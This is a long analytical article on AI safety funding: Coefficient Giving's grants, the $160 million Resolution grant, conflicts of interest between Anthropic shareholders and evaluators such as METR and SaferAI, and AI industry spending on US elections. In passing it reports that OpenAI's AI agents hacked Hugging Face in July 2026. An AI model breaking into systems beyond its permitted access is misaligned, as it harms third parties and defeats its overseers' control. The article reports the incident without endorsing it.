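In his letter of March 2026, Berger wrote, "For years I had struggled to crisply articulate our track record." Coefficient Giving reports saving more than 100,000 lives through its global health work. In AI, it reports that it "jumpstarted the field" in 2015 and supported people who went on to do important work. But these AI claims concern the number of researchers and their standing among colleagues, and the letter does not estimate how much the researchers have reduced the risk.

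The evidence that Coefficient built up the field is fairly strong. Hazell also says it seeded organisations and careers that would not otherwise exist. Grantmakers have an interest in saying so, but few other donors could have paid in the early years. Redwood Research offers a more concrete sign of usefulness. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. This shows that a company in serious trouble wanted the skills philanthropy had paid for, but it doesn't show whether the investigation made the next incident less likely.

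Berger told Semafor that recent progress in AI makes the early bets "look quite prescient". That progress supports his colleagues' prediction that AI would become powerful and hard to control. But it is poor evidence that the grants succeeded, because a funder can be right about a danger and still pay for work that does nothing to reduce it.

The most disputed grant is one of the earliest, the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 to OpenAI, then a small non-profit. Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board. Both moves were made largely in the hope of influencing how OpenAI handled safety. Five years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the race that many AI safety researchers now fear. The grant was small compared with what OpenAI later raised from investors, so it probably did not change the pace of AI much. There is also little public evidence that the board seat made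 OpenAI safer. People who know the history well still disagree about whether the grant helped or hurt.

Coefficient has admitted to one clear mistake, moving too slowly. Berger's letter refers to a "slow start" in technical AI safety. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants in that area, wrote earlier that a lack of grantmaking staff held back spending for a year or two. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both statements are about grants Coefficient did not make. Public accounts of large AI safety grants it made and now regrets are much harder to find, which is odd for a funder that expects many of its grants to fail.

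Coefficient wrote in a recruitment post that its staff learn from a decade of watching earlier grants and from "special funder access to private information about grantees". Confidentiality is often reasonable, since few leaders would speak frankly about their problems if the conversation might become public. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes much smaller grants, discloses more than most. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported on 327 grants that it paid between January 2022 and April 2023, but 52 recipients asked the fund not to publish details. The report describes what the fund paid for and how many applications it accepted (half of those it considered seriously), but readers can learn little from it about what the grants achieved.

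Outside evaluation is rare. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and recommended it. The reviewers mostly examined the quality of the fund's reasoning because they could not measure its results. Both groups belonged to the same parent charity at the time. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and writes favourably about AI safety grantmaking, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. A donor who wants an independent check on the field would have to commission one, perhaps for a few million dollars, which is far less than donors are now giving.

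### $160 million for a month-old organisation

Resolution began in June 2026 under the name Sequent and had announced Coefficient's grant by 10 July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, and from Timaeus, a small research non-profit. A year earlier, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended a $276,000 grant to Timaeus.

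Resolution's founders argue in *Sequent scale and automation* that AI companies mostly test their models and fix the faults they find, which gives little assurance about how the models will behave in untested situations. Resolution wants scientific and mathematical reasons to expect that good behaviour will carry over to those situations. Because AI systems can now run experiments and do advanced mathematics, it hopes to automate much of the research, which takes a lot of computing power. A large organisation can also afford the security that companies may demand before they share unreleased models. The founders stayed outside the companies partly because "We might need to yell" if they find only obstacles.

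Coefficient's reasons are mostly about time and people. It thinks that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that a new organisation needs time to hire and plan before then. When it has high confidence in a team, it now prefers to give a lot of money from the start. Coefficient could judge Irving partly on a research record that goes back many years. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

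Resolution acknowledges that all of its research bets could fail and that automation may not work in time, partly because AI systems make mistakes that are hard to catch in work that depends on a researcher's taste. It also acknowledges that existing non-profits working on alignment theory have not yet changed how companies build their largest models, and that it may take experienced researchers away from other new groups. It does not plan to train beginners.

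Resolution plans to prove results under simplifying assumptions and then try to bring actual training closer to those assumptions, but it does not expect to prove that real neural networks are safe. A computer can check the proofs line by line, but people still have to judge whether they apply to the systems that companies sell.

The grant has some safeguards. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Several research directors will run separate programmes with considerable freedom, so one person's mistake should not ruin all the work. Resolution will also publish most of its work by default, which lets outsiders criticise it.

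The conditions on the $52 million are the weak point because they test whether Resolution can grow. An organisation that hired 60 excellent people and had them pursue the wrong research would still meet them, and the published terms include no research milestones. Resolution has also said it will either make progress on alignment or find evidence that alignment is hard. A negative result could be extremely valuable, but a goal this broad makes it difficult to say what would count as failure.

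This will matter most when Resolution asks for more money. If it can demonstrate success, it hopes to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million. New donors who know little about the field may treat Coefficient's $160 million as proof of quality, although Coefficient decided to give it before there was any research to assess.

### Does measurement favour smaller problems?

Critics of this approach argue that a funder cannot improve if it never learns whether its grants work. They say it will choose grants based on fashion, friendship and confident writing, and that when it chooses badly, people whom the same money would have helped go without. At $5,000 per life, $160 million would save about 32,000 children.

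Defenders reply that donors who insist on measurable results will put their money where measuring is easy, which may not be where the danger is greatest. In 1991 nobody could have shown by experiment that securing Soviet warheads would prevent a nuclear attack, and waiting for proof would have been foolish. Basic science and campaigns to change the law often seem impossible to measure for years before they produce results. Coefficient found the campaign for more house-building hard to judge at first but can now point to new laws in New York and California.

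The reply justifies spending some money on existential risk without outcome data. It does much less to justify any particular grant, because it applies equally to a brilliant research group and a useless one. The comparison with house-building is also imperfect, because a housing campaigner can eventually count the homes built.

Funders could learn more than they do now without measuring extinction risk. Before making a grant, they could write down what they expect to see after two years, with probabilities, and later publish how often they were right. A grantmaker whose 30% predictions come true about 30% of the time has shown some understanding of the field, even if the link between its grants and extinction risk remains unproven. Resolution and Coefficient could start now by saying which findings would lead them to abandon each line of research and who outside the two organisations will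 check for them.

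## Can researchers and evaluators be independent of donors who own shares in AI companies?

Several of the donors most willing to fund outside checks on AI companies own shares in those companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates Anthropic's models, depends much more on Anthropic's permission to see the company's models and records, which no donor can supply, than on Anthropic's share price. The best-known public charge, that METR depends on that share price, is mostly wrong about METR's funding.

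### A conflict without personal profit

Suppose a charity owns $15 billion of shares in an AI company and also pays researchers who test the company's models. If the researchers publish a finding that lowers the share price by 5%, the charity loses $750 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Nobody at the charity loses money personally, but the charity can now pay for fewer malaria nets and less research, so even an unselfish grantmaker has a reason to hope the company does well.

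The example resembles the case of Moskovitz and Tuna, who moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit. They gave up any personal profit from the shares, but the non-profit still gains or loses money as the share price changes.

The only public estimate of the stake's recent size comes from a hostile source, Kevin Bass, a commentator who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic. He posted on X as kevinnbass (2026) that the shares were worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion some sixteen months later. Anthropic's valuation rose about as fast over that period, from $61.5 billion to roughly $1 trillion, so he may have extrapolated the second figure from the first, which would be reasonable. At the last private price of $59 a share, $7.7 billion is about 130 million shares, or 0.7% of the company. Those shares would be worth $15 billion at early December prices if the non-profit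 has not sold any.

Bass also writes that the shares belong to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, and make up most of its portfolio. The couple's spokesperson did not name the non-profit. As a private foundation, Good Ventures must list its investments in its tax returns, so anyone can check the claim once its 2025 return is public.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on AI safety funding, reports that Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on its board. If he still owns his shares himself, he could profit from them. Tallinn has said he invests in AI companies partly to have a voice on safety inside them.

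Anthropic's employees are about to become donors too, and most will still own shares after giving some away. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell before the listing, and that many staff seem to think the company is undervalued. Donors who believe that will probably keep their remaining shares for years.

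Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants.

### Does METR depend on Anthropic's share price?

METR studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. Bass replied that METR was not a third party, writing that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He argued that Good Ventures gets richer as Anthropic's shares rise and pays for most of the AI safety field, so METR cannot risk harming Anthropic.

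METR's statements contradict the payroll claim. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and according to its donation page, it declines gifts made or directed by their employees. The rule on employee gifts seems to have become stricter. In an earlier fundraising note, METR's founder, who posts as elizabethbarnes, mentioned looser limits that excluded senior decision-makers and kept money from employees below half of the total.

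METR's link to Good Ventures is mostly historical. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. METR does not currently list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters. Its first large sum came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many donors. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the project raised about $38 million for joint work with the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR.

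SE Gyges (2026), a more careful critic, thinks Coefficient's money still reaches METR indirectly. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges writes that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, the $10 million would not show that METR needs Anthropic's shares to rise, because Coefficient's past grants came overwhelmingly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune.

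Bass missed better evidence in METR's list of supporters, which includes Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list also includes Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in the same round as Tallinn, and individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has bought Anthropic shares. METR does not publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget comes from these donors. Other supporters, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, have no comparable tie to Anthropic.

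Bass's theory also makes no clear prediction, because almost any finding by METR would fit it. Bass accuses METR of both protecting Anthropic's share price and promoting fear of AI. The first motive would lead it to report that Anthropic's models are safe, and the second that they are dangerous. The most convenient finding for a donor with both interests would be that AI is very dangerous and that Anthropic handles it better than its rivals.

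#### Dependence on access

AI companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. SE Gyges argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and amount to payment in kind. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, avoids this kind of payment by buying the cars it tests from ordinary dealers. METR could likewise buy access to released models, but companies do not sell access to unreleased ones.

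An evaluator therefore needs a good relationship with the companies, and METR admits that this need has affected its work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of any private information. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Avoiding comparisons makes favouritism harder to detect, because the obvious test is whether METR judges Anthropic more gently than it judges Google or OpenAI.

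Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. It also set out a standard of independence under which an evaluator should own no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. As far as anyone has shown, METR owns no equity in Anthropic, but it is not clearly independent operationally, since Anthropic can withdraw the access that METR's work depends on.

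The first large report under the new arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence. Disclosing the redactions is better than making them silently, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

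METR has criticized Anthropic fairly bluntly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence of the level of risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Even so, an evaluator trying to protect Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to publish such criticism.

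Friendships may affect independence as much as grants do. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The field is so small that these ties are hard to avoid. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. METR's website now lists Greenblatt as a staff member.

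### SaferAI's falling scores

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how well AI companies manage risk, has a more direct link to an Anthropic shareholder, because Tallinn is its primary funder, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The essay also says that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives input on projects including the rating method, and that SaferAI has no published conflict-of-interest policy. The essay may be wrong on these details, since it puts Coefficient's total giving across all causes at $336 million, a small fraction of what Coefficient reports.

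SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria. It cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9, and later to the equivalent of 1.7. A rater trying to please Tallinn as an investor would have little reason to lower Anthropic's score. But Anthropic still ranks first, and customers who compare AI companies may care more about the ranking than the score.

The Future of Life Institute, which asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies, published a similar ranking. In July 2025, Anthropic received the panel's highest grade, a C+. This makes it more likely that Anthropic earned its place in SaferAI's table, though the institute is also linked to Tallinn, who co-founded it.

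### How funding can affect research

A donor's interests can bias what researchers find, keep them from asking some questions, or make them hold back what they know. Each problem has a different remedy, and an honest researcher can avoid biased findings but still leave some questions unasked or hold back what they know.

#### Biased findings

The best evidence on whether funding influences findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Manufacturer-funded studies were 27% more likely than independent ones to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-funded studies would.

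The sponsored studies scored no worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably enters through choices those measures miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one or leaving bad results unpublished. An AI evaluator makes similar choices about which version of a model to test, how hard to try to make it misbehave, and what counts as a pass.

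The difference can be much larger when authors have more room for judgement. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94% of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others.

The medical findings apply only partly to AI safety. A drug company funds tests of its own product and often designs the trial. Coefficient does not make AI models, and the non-profit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares probably owns less than 1% of Anthropic. Many safety donors also started giving because they thought AI was dangerous, which may push their grantees towards alarming findings. The medical studies are good evidence that funding can bias honest people, but they cannot show the direction or size of the bias in AI safety.

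There is little direct evidence on AI. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace at four leading universities had taken money from large technology companies. The study did not measure whether the money affected results. No published study seems to have compared AI safety findings funded by donors who own AI shares with those funded by other donors. With so few evaluators, even a real difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

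#### Questions nobody pays to ask

Even if all the research a donor funds is honest, the donor can shape what a field knows by choosing which questions to fund. Alice Fabbri and colleagues (2018) reviewed 36 studies of corporate sponsorship across medicine, nutrition and other fields, and concluded that companies steer research towards products they can sell and away from questions that matter more for public health. In AI, a donor with a stake in Anthropic might pay for research on making powerful models safe and neglect research on whether anyone should build them.

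*Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety group, who said the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." Coefficient had declined his request for $1 million. Rejected applicants often blame the funder, so his account is weak evidence of bias towards Anthropic, but it does show how much a project depends on one funder's decision when it has no other realistic source of money.

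Tallinn's giving shows that a donor who owns shares in Anthropic can still fund work that threatens their value. His fund supports the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want an international ban on building superintelligent AI. Such a ban would end much of Anthropic's business, so an investor trying to protect his shares would not fund that campaign. It is much less certain that newly rich employees will be as tolerant of groups that want to shut down their employer.

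#### Self-censorship

People who hope for a grant may withhold criticism without anyone asking them to. This effect is the hardest to document because unpublished criticism leaves no record. METR's account of the claims it left out is the clearest example among AI evaluators, though the pressure came from AI companies rather than donors.

An organisation that depends on one donor is more tempted to keep quiet. Redwood Research's reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, the year before Coefficient's $36 million grant. Accounting may explain part of the drop, since American charities often record a multi-year grant all at once. Still, an organisation that spends about $3 million a year and is waiting for one large funding decision has good reason not to annoy the donor. Grantees could be asked in an inexpensive anonymous survey whether they had dropped a project or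 softened a criticism for fear of losing money.

### Which safeguards would help?

The funders' main reply is that the alternatives are worse. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Alexander Berger told Semafor, which had described Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. He argued that philanthropy can pay for safeguards before governments are ready to, and that one would not necessarily want the companies "regulating themselves". He is right that refusing all money from people with AI shares would have left less outside scrutiny, particularly in the field's early years. But the donors could remove most of the conflict by selling their shares, without cutting any grants.

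**Disclosure** is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but practice varies widely. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lists every gift of $70,000 or more on its *Funders* page with the date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. METR names many donors but gives no amounts. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to declare close friends, partners, former employers and financial interests at least once a year, and its legal team can take them off a case. The policy's public summary covers staff but does not mention shares owned by the donors whose money they give away.

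Disclosure can also make bias worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, and when they had to disclose this incentive they suggested about $24. Disclosure seems to have made them feel freer to exaggerate. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps other researchers look for bias, but donors should not assume that it removes the bias.

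**Selling the shares** removes the financial conflict completely. Moving them to a non-profit has made this easier, because charities pay little or no tax on the gains. If the owner is a private foundation, selling $15 billion of shares would cost roughly $200 million in tax, or 1.4%. The lock-up probably prevents a large sale before May 2027, but the non-profit could already announce a timetable for selling. The best argument for keeping the shares is mission hedging, since they would gain value if AI progressed rapidly, but a fund of chipmakers and power companies would too, with a weaker tie to the company being evaluated.

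**Separating investment from grantmaking** is a weaker substitute. A donor can give one team control of the shares and forbid it from talking to the team that chooses grants. That prevents anyone from timing a sale around an unpublished safety report. Coefficient already bans its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list. But even with separate teams, grantmakers would still know that a large Anthropic stake pays for their budgets.

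An evaluator with several funders is harmed less when one leaves, and METR has gone furthest in diversifying its funding. But the number of donors matters less than whether their wealth comes from the same source, so an evaluator gains little from having ten donors who all own Anthropic shares. The Next Web warns that if AI shares fell, budgets for checking AI companies would shrink just when the case for scrutiny grew stronger. An evaluator could protect itself by limiting the share of its budget that comes from people with large AI holdings. Small indirect holdings should not count toward that limit, because many ordinary endowments will own a little of Anthropic through stock funds now that it is a listed company.

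Some evaluators support payment by the AI companies. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and older industries. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

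An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports that view. Factories there had always chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the existing system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

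This study is the closest here to what METR and Accenture do, because it tested a different way of hiring evaluators and not just the effect of a donor's money. It changed several things at once, so the pooled payment may not explain the whole effect. The repeat measurements would also be harder to copy in AI, because two competent teams can disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

Public money could fill such a pool. METR already receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small income from a contract with the European AI Office. But many governments want their own AI companies to win, and a minister can cut a budget as easily as a donor can. Unlike Moskovitz, Tallinn and Anthropic's employees, though, governments can pass a law that requires a company to admit an evaluator it did not choose.

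## How much influence over AI policy does the money buy?

A law forcing AI companies to admit outside evaluators would have to pass Congress or a state legislature, and donors on both sides already spend heavily to influence lawmakers. Their money seems to buy access to officials fairly reliably, but it has been much less effective in elections. AI political groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Safety groups and the AI industry each saw the candidate they spent the most to elect lose.

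Donors can try to influence policy by paying the salaries of fellows who work in government, giving grants to think tanks, funding lobbying groups, or spending on elections. Charities can pay for all of these except elections, though the law limits their lobbying. Critics often add these sums together, which makes the election money look much larger than it is.

### Fellows and think tanks

The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that places technology specialists as fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported that most of its money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and that its fellows were working on AI policy in Senate offices and at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. Critics told Politico that the fellows could draw lawmakers' attention to extinction risk and away from harms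 AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it had no particular policy agenda and that its funder did not direct the fellows' work.

Both accounts could be accurate. Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, argued in 2006 that lobbying works mostly as a subsidy that helps lawmakers do more of what they already wanted to do. If a donor pays for a specialist to work for a senator who worries about AI, the senator can write a bill that the office would otherwise have had no time for. The donor has then influenced policy without changing anyone's mind or giving the specialist instructions.

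Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

Politico described more direct influence through RAND, a large research institute that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND staff helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report their most powerful models and safety test results to the government. RAND replied that officials had asked for its expertise and that funders did not determine its conclusions. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House, so RAND would probably have had officials' attention without the grants. The money may have mattered more because it paid for staff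 who had detailed proposals ready when officials asked.

This influence did not last. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Since then, much of the fight has been over whether Congress should override state AI laws, and donors have put far more money into elections.

### Lobbying for and against state laws

Technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to *The Influence Machine*, an essay critical of the industry. That total covers all their lobbying, including on tax and competition law, so they spent less than that on AI rules.

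The money did not win safety donors the law that many of them wanted most. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had child-safety campaigners, trade unions and many conservatives, and the vote was so lopsided that it would have gone the same way without safety donors.

In 2026, a compromise bill failed to win over the safety groups. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have turned the most ambitious state safety rules into federal law while overriding many other state laws on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group with ties to the political network Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. In *The Flood*, Leicht complains that the advertisements ignored the bill's safety benefits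 and may discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. Leicht liked the draft but thinks it was very unlikely to pass even without the advertisements, so its difficulties are weak evidence of the campaign's influence.

### Sums announced, raised and spent

Most of the election money goes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. They must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

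Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. It copied the structure of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*

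Public First Action, which two former members of Congress founded to oppose Leading the Future, supports stronger AI safeguards. It funds three super PACs and, as a 501(c)(4), does not have to name its donors. A third group, Innovation Council Action, also a 501(c)(4), supports the Trump administration's AI agenda.

| Group | Announced or claimed | Found in federal election records | Known spending on congressional races |
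|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | Over $140 million raised or committed | $80.8 million raised | $37.6 million |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | Over $80 million raised by June 2026 | $24.3 million passed to the super PACs | About $15 million on one race alone |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million | Nothing by June 2026 | Nothing by June 2026 |

The $140 million for Leading the Future includes promises. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes a total of $125 million to FEC filings and reports that the group had paid out about $52 million. That would have left $73 million, but according to Stan, the group finished the elections with just over $20 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on FEC filings, gives a lower figure of $75.1 million raised by the main committee,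 which would have left about $23 million and fits the reported balance much better. The $125 million probably comes from the group's own publicity, since NOTUS, a Washington news site, reported the same figure as a total that included affiliated non-profits.

The network spent less than half of the $80.8 million on congressional races. It still held some of the rest, and had spent roughly $23 million on other things, such as staff, state politics and issue campaigns. It pledged $5 million to support a candidate for governor of Florida, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about competition with China, as *The Influence Machine* recounts. Viewers were not told who had paid for the videos.

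Public First Action's best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stipulated that neither gift could be used to influence an election. Bloomberg Government reported the first gift under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), although the gift's terms forbid that use. The restriction has a limited effect, because if Anthropic pays for a group's policy staff and public education, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs, which can spend it on campaigns.

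Innovation Council Action announced its $100 million AI push in March. Three months later, Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no federal election spending by the group and no advertisements on Google or Meta. The group's promotional video had 15 views. A spokesperson said that earlier reports about its spending plans remained accurate.

The safety groups and their opponents spent comparable amounts in these elections. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a June count in which groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million. By the end of the elections, Leading the Future accounted for less than half of the $79 million total. The industry may still have spent more overall, because these figures leave out state races, for which super PACs funded by Meta had $65 million ready.

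Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and executives gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The figure shows how much AI wealth has entered politics, but it combines donations from two camps that were trying to defeat each other. It also counts some money toward an effort to elect candidates even though Anthropic had barred that money from elections.

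### What did the money achieve?

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on the safety of advanced AI. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other safety groups brought that total to $19 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

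Observers had expected Lasher to win from the start, and he had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, though Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its main target, Bores, despite being outspent by more than two to one. Even if the industry's money decided the race, the winner also supported regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised much the same AI rules as Bores. On election night he told both AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

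In the November Senate race in South Carolina, groups in the industry's Leading the Future network spent $5.2 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham, about half of what the network spent on the whole general election. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements, since Democrats won control of Congress that night and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

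#### Why win rates mislead

Political groups like to publish the share of their candidates who won, and Fairshake claimed about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divides the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Fairshake won 84 of its 92 races, only one more than a group whose money had no effect could expect to win. Such a group could back the same 74 favourites and pick candidates in the 18 close races by tossing a coin. It would expect to win all 74 and half of the 18, or 83 races, a success rate of 90%.

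A low win rate can mislead too. Donors often spend most where their candidate is struggling, which makes the money look useless even if it reduces the margin of defeat. When one side responds to the other's spending by spending more, as happened in New York, the effects may cancel out.

Experiments avoid these problems because they assign the treatment at random. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, mostly of canvassing, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choices in general elections was zero. They found more signs of persuasion in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. This suggests that AI groups had a better chance of affecting the result in Manhattan than in South Carolina.

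The evidence that money buys access is stronger. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told randomly chosen offices that the attendees were political donors, and the others only that they were constituents. Members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend a meeting when told the attendees were donors. The experiment did not test whether those meetings changed any votes.

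#### Fear of being the next target

Election spending could also work by frightening politicians who are not in the race. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leicht writes that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking positions on AI, and *The Influence Machine* relays similar claims from people working on AI policy in Washington. None of this is well documented, and election results would not show the spending's effect on a representative who quietly dropped a bill to avoid being targeted as Bores was.

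The midterms probably made that threat weaker. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Politicians can also see that the advertisements rarely argue for or against AI rules, so a candidate who wins this way owes something to the donors but has no mandate from voters on AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for one advertisement praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's super PACs also changed their message about Trump to suit the audience.

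### Subpoenas and official inquiries

Recipients of safety money have also come under legal pressure. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk to stop its restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed documents about funding and any links to Musk from several non-profits that had criticised the plan. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small AI safety group. OpenAI demanded his communications with Musk, including any about safety legislation that Encode supported.

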